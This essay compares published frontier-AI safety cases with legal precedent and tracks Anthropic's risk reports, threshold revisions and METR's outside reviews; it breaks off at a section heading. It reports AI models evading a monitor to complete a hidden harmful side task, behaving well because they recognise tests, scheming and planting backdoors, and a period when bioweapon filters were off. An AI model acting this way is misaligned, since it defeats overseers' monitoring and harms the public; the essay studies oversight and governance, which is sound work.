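# Can published safety cases for frontier AI models build norms the way case law does?

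## What a safety case is and what makes a decision a precedent

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people can accept the risks of using a system in a particular setting. The practice developed in British industry, and in fields such as nuclear power and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, have begun to publish safety cases or similar documents, and outside reviewers have begun to publish criticism of them.

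Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries make general rules by deciding particular disputes. A judge gives reasons for a decision, and later judges must follow it or explain why it does not apply. Published safety cases might build norms for AI in the same way, or legislators and regulators might have to write rules in advance. The answer depends partly on how much a safety case has in common with a court decision, which is less than the shared word "case" suggests.

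### The four parts of a safety case

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and for how long. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, often as a maximum probability of some harm. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence (test results, expert judgments, reports from outsiders who tried to break the system) supports those claims. A safety case has to reach a conclusion about an outcome, so a list of tests that a developer ran is not a safety case without an explanation of why passing them makes the risk acceptable.

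Suppose a developer wants to release a model called Larch 2. The safety case below is invented, much shortened, and loosely based on a sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

| Part | The case for Larch 2 | What the case for Larch 3 could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Anyone with a free account can use Larch 2 online. We will write a new case after one year, or once further training exceeds 10 per cent of the original computing power." | The expiry terms |
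| Objectives | "The chance that Larch 2 causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year." | All of it, with the name changed |
| Arguments | "A model that completes fewer than 6 of our 60 laboratory-planning tasks, even after training on worked solutions, cannot give a novice decisive help with a biological weapon. Larch 2 completes fewer than 6." | The first sentence |
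| Evidence | "Larch 2 completed 2 tasks. An outside team with four weeks of access raised that to 4." | The design of the test, but none of the results |

The first sentence under "arguments" names no model, so any developer could reuse it. It is part of what Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it is too weak to do the harm. A full inability argument has to establish more than the table shows, including that the extra training draws out what the model can do and that the testers are about as inventive as the people who would misuse it. Clymer and colleagues think the second point is hard to justify, since no team will think of every strategy. They also expect that as systems grow more capable, inability arguments will be replaced by arguments that controls prevent the system from doing harm, then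 that the system is trustworthy, and eventually that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A decision about Larch 2 would therefore be of little use as a precedent for a later model that completes all 60 tasks.

A safety case concerns one system, whereas a company's safety framework is a company-wide policy that applies to every frontier model it builds. The framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. A safety case can draw on the framework, but Buhl and colleagues insist that it must also defend the framework, because showing that Larch 2 stayed under the company's own threshold proves little unless the threshold is in the right place. A risk report, the form Anthropic uses, is a developer's published assessment of the risks its models pose, in which the developer doesn't claim to have met a fixed safety standard.

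### How courts use earlier decisions

A precedent comes from a dispute over the law itself. Most court cases create none, because the parties agree about the law and the court only decides whose account of the facts to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a judgment that sets a precedent into the facts, the disputed legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result. The ruling is called the holding, or *ratio decidendi*, and later courts must take it into account. Everything else in the judgment is *obiter dictum*, a passing remark that later judges may find helpful but can ignore.

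A court's holding binds the courts below it. Appeal courts usually treat their own earlier holdings as binding too, though many can overrule them by openly replacing the old rule with a different one. Thinking the old decision was wrong is generally not enough; it may have to be plainly wrong. Decisions from another state or country have only persuasive authority, so a judge may adopt their reasoning but doesn't have to.

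A court that cannot overrule a precedent can still distinguish it by pointing to a relevant difference in the facts. According to the encyclopedia entry, the new ruling must keep every factor in the old holding, add at least one, and still support the result of the old case. If a court has held that someone who receives trust property as a gift must give it back, for example, a later court may make an exception for a recipient who has since relied on the gift to her detriment. In practice, these limits leave courts a good deal of room. In the lecture *Precedent in English Law*, UK Supreme Court judge Leggatt (2024) recalls how Lord Denning treated an earlier decision he disliked, which concerned a paint shop. Denning accepted that it might bind the court if a case about another such paint shop came up.

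Precedent has two kinds of authority, and safety cases could acquire one without the other. A decision has theoretical authority when the circumstances in which the court made it give good reason to think it is correct. It has practical authority when later courts must apply it because the earlier court decided it, even if it was wrong. A careful safety case could easily acquire theoretical authority, and other developers would learn from it, but the common law depends on practical authority.

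A holding is also less definite than the textbook definition implies. According to *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023), the US Supreme Court alone has in recent years used four accounts of what a holding is. The narrowest includes only the proposition that these facts lead to this outcome, and the broadest includes any proposition in the reasoning that led the court to its answer. Leggatt adds that a rule of case law, unlike a statute, has no authoritative wording. Lawyers argue for generations about how far a famous rule reaches, and their arguments go beyond the words the judge first used.

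In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) retraces a line of New York decisions that shows how such a rule grows. The question was when a supplier owes a duty of care to people who bought nothing from him. In *Thomas v. Winchester*, a seller mislabelled a poison and sold it to a druggist, who resold it. The injured customer recovered damages from the original seller because a mislabelled poison is likely to hurt whoever gets it. That decision alone could be read as a rule about poisons. But in *Devlin v. Smith* (1882), the court held a contractor liable to a painter's workmen for injuries from a scaffold he had built for the painter, though a scaffold is dangerous only when badly built. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer and was thrown out when the spokes of a wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick argued that the old rule covered only things whose normal function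 is to injure, such as poisons and explosives. Cardozo answered that the rule could no longer be so limited after *Devlin*. He held that a manufacturer must take care with any product that is reasonably certain to endanger life if negligently made, when the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without fresh tests.

That one opinion illustrates almost every term defined above. The holding begins with the words "We hold, then". Cardozo left open whether the makers of component parts owe the same duty, because the case did not require an answer. He confined an awkward earlier decision about an exploding boiler to its own facts. He drew on the reasoning of an English judge, which did not bind him, and declined to follow a federal decision that had gone the other way on cars. He overruled nothing, but Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, dissenting, thought the court had gone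 further than in any case it had yet approved. The rule's future then depended on other courts. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) recounts how New York's mid-level appeal courts both helped and hindered its development.

### Five conditions for becoming precedent

The New York cases suggest what a document would need before it could do the same work for AI.

1. It is public. Cardozo could trace the rule from the poison to the scaffold because anyone could read the earlier decisions. Safety cases may contain trade secrets or dangerous details, and Buhl and colleagues warn that developers may not publish them in full.

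2. It gives reasons. If a regulator stamps the Larch 2 case "approved" and stops there, the next applicant learns that Larch 2 passed but not which sentence carried the decision. Nobody can extract a holding from a stamp.

3. Someone with authority accepts or rejects it. This person or institution is the deciding body. Until it acts, the general sentence about 60 laboratory tasks is only a proposal.

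4. Later cases can be compared with it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's. They propose standard templates, and a registry in which overseers could compare verified cases.

5. Departing from it has a cost. Barber (2023), in *Why Precedent Works*, locates precedent in one judge's capacity to constrain another, and finds the constraint hard to explain, because the formal rules of precedent are often too vague to produce it. Part of the cost is the labour of justification: a judge who wants to move the law has to argue that the move fits what came before, and the further the move, the harder the argument. A regulator who could ignore last year's decision without a word would face no such cost.

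Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro meets some of these conditions and misses others. It argues, with unusually explicit reasoning, that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model or was a research exercise. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied a definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Without definitions of these terms, another developer could not tell whether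 its own model was in the same situation.

Researchers also disagree about whether safety cases should generate general rules at all. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn them into hard standards wherever possible. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this defeats the purpose of a safety case, which developers should keep revising from the first design decisions until the system is retired: "Safety cases are not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules." The objection is stronger against codified rules, which are written in general terms before the cases arise, than against precedent. A deciding body that can distinguish an earlier case does not have to apply it where it no longer fits.

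### Brief and judgment

The deciding body is the hardest of the five conditions to supply, because the party that wants approval writes the safety case. That makes a safety case much more like a litigant's brief than a judgment, which comes from someone who has no stake in the result and has heard both sides. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed a widely used method for building safety cases, acknowledge in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that "we are engaged in building a case to support the system". In principle, a reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports the common criticism that in practice authors presume the system safe and then collect evidence to support that.

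Specialists mostly respond by proposing that someone argue against the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, want outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. Clymer and colleagues propose that third-party experts submit a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case, putting the AI system on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, not an addition to them, and that the British defence ministry considered and rejected the idea.

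A safety case improves when someone argues against it. DeepMind's case depends on the premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human saboteur to do severe harm. The outside reviewers responded with examples of accidents, including the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which hit 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, with no stealth involved. Their other main example, a trading firm's $460 million loss, falls short of their own threshold for severe harm. One could also reply that accidents are a poor test of a claim about deliberate sabotage under supervision. Both positions are reasonable, but nobody was responsible for deciding between them.

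The same gap appears in deciding how much doubt to tolerate. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, with only seven components, and calculated that 95 per cent confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. Engineering standards for cars and aircraft software set how much rigour each level of risk requires. Frontier AI had no such standard when they wrote, so each developer had to decide for itself whether 95 per cent was enough. A reasoned ruling that a particular level of confidence was or was not sufficient would be a holding in the full sense, which briefs cannot provide, however many there are.

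If safety cases produce precedent, it will lie in the reasoned decisions to accept or reject them, and the safety cases will supply the facts and arguments. Buick's argument about poisons and explosives has a place in the law today because Cardozo wrote down why it failed. The deciding body need not be a court, since states develop binding custom among themselves without a court that has authority over them all. A regulator or an industry board might serve for AI, but some body has to decide, and others have to give weight to its decisions.

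### Consistency, drift and capture

A regime could meet all five conditions and still produce bad norms. Three tests apply to each regime in the following sections.

Consistency means that like cases get the same result, regardless of who decides them or when. If one reviewer passes Larch 2 with a score of 4 tasks out of 60 and another fails a rival model with the same score and safeguards, the regime is inconsistent unless someone can identify a relevant difference. Buhl and colleagues consider this a weakness of safety cases compared with specific rules, because safety cases depend so heavily on the regulator's judgment. Precedent is supposed to remedy this. Without it, Leggatt says, judges would do whatever they thought right.

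Drift happens when the accepted standard changes gradually through small steps, none of which anyone chose as a change of standard. Say Larch 3 completes 6 tasks, and the reviewer lets it through because 6 is so close to the limit. Larch 4 completes 8, which is close to Larch 3. After a few more rounds the limit has gone, and no document records a decision to drop it. Courts are prone to this too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes how precedents stretch past their original terms when people tolerate one small change after another, which is easier because most rules are vague at their edges. The test for drift is whether anyone ever has to acknowledge the change and restate the rule in its wider form. The law also moved from poison to a car wheel in modest steps, but Cardozo did both of these things and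 gave a dissenter something definite to attack.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases could reduce it or make it worse. Subjective review leaves more room for undue favours, and a regulator who never has to work out what adequate safety practice looks like may come to depend on the industry's expertise. But companies may find it easier to lobby over one set of written rules than over many separate reviews. When decisions set precedents, every later applicant can cite a single lenient one. If the regulator has to publish its reasons, though, outsiders can at least see the favour and object to it.

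## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Anthropic's risk reports on its Claude models are the longest published series of documents resembling safety cases for frontier AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has publicly reviewed several of them. The series began with a practice run in October 2025, and by August 2026 it included a 186-page report on the company as a whole. In that time Anthropic extended one report's conclusion to a later model, revised a published rating, and rewrote the thresholds it measures its models against. Courts do similar things with precedents, but under constraints that others set, while Anthropic mostly sets its own.

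### The pilot report and its stated scope

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the pilot as practice for obligations that Anthropic's policy might later impose. According to the summary of Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), the pilot took six months and used information from hundreds of people. It assessed the risk of sabotage, in which Claude Opus 4 would, on its own initiative and against its developers' intentions, do something that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and added that its staff could not agree on a numerical probability.

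The argument starts from three general claims about Opus 4: it is unreliable at complex tasks that need more than tens of minutes of independent work, it can't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. In one test of the second claim, Anthropic gave the model a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and had another model watch for suspicious behaviour. When Opus 4 could reason in a private scratchpad, it succeeded in completing the side task undetected in 26 per cent of attempts. When the monitor could read its extended thinking, it never succeeded, because it kept mentioning the side task there despite instructions not to.

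Anthropic did not think the three claims were enough by themselves, so it also examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as planting a backdoor for a future model or skewing the advice that reaches a government. For each pathway, it listed the factors that reduce the risk and rated their strength.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion. METR's main objection, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), is that a model might learn to act on misaligned goals without ever putting them into words, which would make clean transcripts weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. Anthropic had also told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible,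 and revised parts of the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, and the final version listed 12, some of them new. A safety case needs this kind of adversarial testing, but most of it happened before publication, and METR managed to interview only one employee to check Anthropic's answers.

The most interesting part of the pilot for precedent is a table near the end, where Anthropic listed thirteen claims its argument depends on and gave an example of what would cast doubt on each. The report would need another look, for instance, if Anthropic deployed a model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing, or if a major government was relying on an AI model for high-stakes decisions. Anthropic was trying to write down in advance the grounds for distinguishing its own decision, which judges usually leave for later courts to settle.

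It then applied them to three newer models. Opus 4.1 fell within the scope, so the old conclusion covered it. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 fell outside it because both were better at recognising when they were being tested, and Sonnet was also more capable. Anthropic went through all thirteen claims for Opus 4.1, and METR agreed with the result. This is the best example in the series of treating like cases alike.

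However, an outsider can't fully check whether Opus 4.1 fell within the scope. That depended partly on how much it differed from Opus 4, and Anthropic redacted some of those details. METR saw them and thought the redactions were appropriate, but said that these and the redacted estimate of the computing power behind Opus 4 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. Another developer arguing that its own upgrade was equally modest would not have those details for comparison.

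The table also leaves a little room for models to drift gradually away from Opus 4. One condition is that no new model may have five times as much reinforcement learning as "the previous nontrivially deployed model covered by this risk report", or an equivalent jump in pretraining. A model with four times the reinforcement learning of Opus 4 would satisfy that condition, and so would its successor with sixteen times as much as Opus 4. Other conditions prevent most of this drift because they refer to Opus 4 itself. For example, a model falls outside the scope if its reasoning improves on Opus 4's by the equivalent of three months of early-2025 progress, however many small steps led there. In the regulation of medical devices, it matters a great deal whether a product is compared with the last one approved or with the original.

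### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the evidence

Anthropic prepared the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, to comply with its own policy rather than as practice. It promised to publish the report shortly after the model's launch in February 2026, so the public got the reasons after the decision to launch. Anthropic again concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) agreed, but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was mainly concerned that Opus 4.6 might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests, and it pointed to some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

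METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible for a reviewer to consider that record, but it is of little use as a precedent because a developer deciding whether to release its next model has no such record for that model.

The same problem is more acute in METR's review of the first company-wide Risk Report, which Anthropic also published in February. METR reviewed only the section on automated research, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based this argument partly on an internal survey about the use of Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and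 METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. But it accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating an entire field.

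Appeal courts also uphold results while replacing the reasoning, and later courts have to follow the new reasoning. METR's replacement reasoning consisted of facts about one model in the spring of 2026, so it gave others little to follow. Its rejection of the original reasoning offers a more general lesson, that a small staff survey cannot support a rating of "very low" for automated research. That would be a good candidate for a holding if METR were a deciding body. But Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for about three months, and no decision depended on the finding.

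Anthropic seems to have moved in the direction METR recommended. Its August report used a new test that measures how many real problems from the company's past a model can trace to their root cause. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 62.8 per cent. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 per cent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. But the report relied on a single interviewee's estimate of progress in robotics.

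Anthropic also revised both February documents after METR had read them. METR then reviewed both the version it first received and the revised version of each document, and advised readers to rely on its review of the first. Otherwise, readers might have compared METR's criticisms with a text that no longer contained the mistakes. Court reports rarely have this problem, because later lawyers normally cite the judgment the court gave.

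### The August report's correction of February's

Anthropic published its second company-wide report on 14 August 2026. The argument about misalignment had become much more formal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through it in detail. Anthropic distinguishes misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is a product:

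*probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

The total risk is the sum of the three products. Eight claims describe the terms in words instead of numbers. One claim, for example, is that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Mowshowitz accepts the equation as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

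Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company chose the higher rating out of caution, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". The caution is welcome, but a later reader can't tell what would justify moving the rating back. Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition seems to separate "very low" from "low" or "medium", and he would be inclined to say "medium".

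The lack of a boundary had already mattered in April, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, as "very low" but higher than for its predecessors. The same label therefore covered Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic thought the risk was rising. The list of pathways also changed, from nine in the pilot to eight in the August report. The August report omits the leaking of secrets to damage the developer, which was the pathway the pilot had been least able to rule out. The pilot also described it as the furthest removed from direct catastrophe, which may be why Anthropic dropped it.

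The more striking revision concerned biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone make them. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with Claude and rate it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. It attributes the lapse to a setting meant for internal use, which had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

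Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of the "very low" it had published, and sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

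February's finding of fact was wrong, and Anthropic said so, which few companies would have done unprompted. The rule did not change, so this was not an overruling. A lawyer could still draw a useful norm from the episode, that a risk report has to cover everyone who can access the model, including contractors whom the developer's vendors have vetted. The earlier review did little to protect anyone who relied on the February rating, because METR had examined the section on automated research and the error was in a different one.

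Anthropic did not ask anyone outside the company to review the August report in full. Instead, it gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The review took 24 minutes and began by stating the model's conflict of interest. It described the section it examined as largely faithful, but called one part more reassuring than the full record supports and objected that Anthropic had redacted all of an especially informative incident. It also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, but did not fully address them before publishing the report.

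### From fixed safety levels to strong arguments

Anthropic writes its risk reports under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions defined AI Safety Levels, each with a list of controls that Anthropic needed in place before training or deploying a sufficiently dangerous model. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped these lists for future models. It instead recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that its systems will not, for example, carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

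Anthropic gives a technical reason and a strategic one. The technical reason is that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough, and it had come to find fixed lists of controls "overly rigid". The strategic reason is competition. The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

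The change had begun by October 2024, when Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, an idea it took partly from safety cases. It did so because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is evidence against relying on codified rules alone, because a developer with inside knowledge wrote rules for itself and they went out of date within about a year.

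But a requirement to make a strong argument means little until someone decides which arguments are strong. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. It wants this done through national regulation if possible, with auditors and standards bodies filling in until then. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about its own reports. Making a strong argument is also a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

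Anthropic's commitments are closer to precedent than the phrase "strong argument" suggests. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the company must keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. Each report must also cover changes since the last one. This is a duty to follow or explain, but it applies only to Anthropic's own past practice, and Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy.

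### How the thresholds changed

Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. The table compares two of the thresholds in the February version with those in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Threshold | February wording | July wording |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | AI that can "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons whose potential damage is "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team no longer has to recruit one of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists. The potential damage need only be "comparable to or worse than" that of COVID-19 |
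| Automated AI research | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate without significant AI help, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely |

The new weapons threshold is wider in that it now covers a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, but it is narrower in the respect that decided the August report. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in that report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, or real help, but do not meet the new threshold. The February threshold used the words "significantly help", which would have been very hard to distinguish from "significant uplift". Anthropic explained publicly that the new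 wording would "better track the threat model of concern". That may well be right, since a model that speeds up an expert team is less alarming than one that replaces the expert. But a court overruling a precedent would normally have to say that the old rule had become inconvenient for the case before it, or at least expect a dissenter to say so.

Mowshowitz objects to this habit in general. He expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold, but seems harmless, to change the threshold or find another way around it. He thinks the purpose of making a commitment is to honour it even when it later looks misguided. He would still let developers loosen thresholds, because otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants the bar for loosening them to be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

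The research threshold changed in a more complicated way. In July, Anthropic said the threshold would not apply in a hypothetical case where AI tools only offset some other slowdown, leaving progress steady or still slowing, because that trend might simply continue. Anthropic explained this narrower reading at some length. But the July wording also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not yet seen.

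In its August report, Anthropic said that its research had become significantly faster but not twice as fast. On 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. An expectation about later models might not have been enough under the February wording, which was about what a given model could do.

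All of these changes are on record because the policy requires a public changelog, but some smaller ones are easier to miss. In February, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on each draft risk report. By July, Anthropic only had to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from people who are not separate from the report's authors. The changelog for April mentions a change in how the company uses internal feedback and describes that month's revisions as mostly clarifications. A standard could drift this way even in a well-documented regime, because each change is public but nobody has to defend it as a change in the standard.

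### The Trust and the outside reviewers

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint directors to Anthropic's board, has the best claim to independence of any body in the company's governance. Since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust and the board must both approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. In ordinary cases, the chief executive makes the decision and the Trust learns of it afterward. The Trust did not ask for an outside review of the August report.

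Anthropic must obtain a review without being asked when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and contains significant redactions. November's announcement therefore makes the requirement much more likely to apply. A redaction is significant if readers would need the missing information to judge whether to agree with the conclusion. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees everything except what the company has a legal reason to withhold, and publishes an opinion on the redactions too. Since July, Anthropic has also had to disclose publicly that each redaction exists. In the same update, it reduced the guaranteed audience for the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

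METR's position has meanwhile become much stronger. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In the November assessment, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. This seriously weakens the assessment as a precedent, because later readers learn what METR concluded but not which facts persuaded it.

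The arrangement also creates a familiar risk of capture, because an examiner who works among the people being examined and needs the company's goodwill for access has reasons to be gentle. METR's published record doesn't suggest that it has been gentle, since it contradicted Anthropic in May and again in November. But neither review gave METR the power to stop anything.

### Other developers

A norm needs more than one company to follow it. Anthropic's policy addresses this with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. These commitments all concern either "highly capable" models (those past the automated-research threshold) or the safeguards that competitors adopt.

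If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay. The practice of others becomes a reason to act, somewhat as the practice of states does in international law. But the commitment to match competitors has a large gap, because one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it and Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong. In April, Anthropic added that it may pause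 in other circumstances too.

Anthropic's policy can raise its standard in response to a rival's good practice, but OpenAI's allows it to lower its standard in response to a rival's bad practice. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it first publicly acknowledged the change. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training safety cases provide for written dissent and for vetoes by the company's leadership. Anthropic's internal disagreement in August became public only because it appeared in a Claude model's output. If OpenAI publishes a written dissent, it could do for a safety case what Chief Judge Bartlett's dissent did in the Buick case. The veto stays inside the company, as the final decision does at Anthropic. *Our first phase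 of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements for METR and three other organisations to work inside OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Shared reviewers may do more for consistency than the developers' own documents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start operating outside the companies' control. A reviewer who asks four companies the same questions gets answers that can be compared, which may not be true of the companies' own reports.

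Developers rarely cite one another. Anthropic's pilot relied mainly on the company's own tests, research and earlier models, and had hardly any choice, since it was the first safety case of its kind from a leading developer. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* comes closer to using one company's report as a standard for others. It credits Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview with discussing how misalignment might spread between copies of a model already in use, and faults xAI, OpenAI and Meta for leaving this out of theirs. In legal terms, this treats Anthropic's report as persuasive authority at most, which others may follow but don't have to. Anthropic says it discloses its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, but when its August report came out, The Next Web found that no rival had published anything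 comparable about its own safeguards.

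## Written rules for frontier AI and who may judge a safety case

Developers seldom cite one another, but their safety policies have become similar, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have drawn on those policies to write laws. The new rules specify much of what a developer must write down and who gets to read it. They mostly leave the developer to propose how much risk is acceptable, so someone still has to judge the proposal.

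### What the companies had in common

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. The idea came from METR, which proposed it in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements.

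| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

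Agreement was weakest on commitments that could stop a product or reveal how dangerous it is. Protecting model weights is also expensive, but companies have their own reasons to prevent their theft.

The counts also make the policies look more alike than they are. Nine contain capability thresholds, but with different baselines. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once several models on the market can give the same help, none of them is unique, so Meta's threshold becomes harder to cross. OpenAI's stays the same because its baseline is fixed at 2021. A reviewer could therefore apply both policies correctly to equally capable models and reach opposite results.

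### How company practice entered the EU Code

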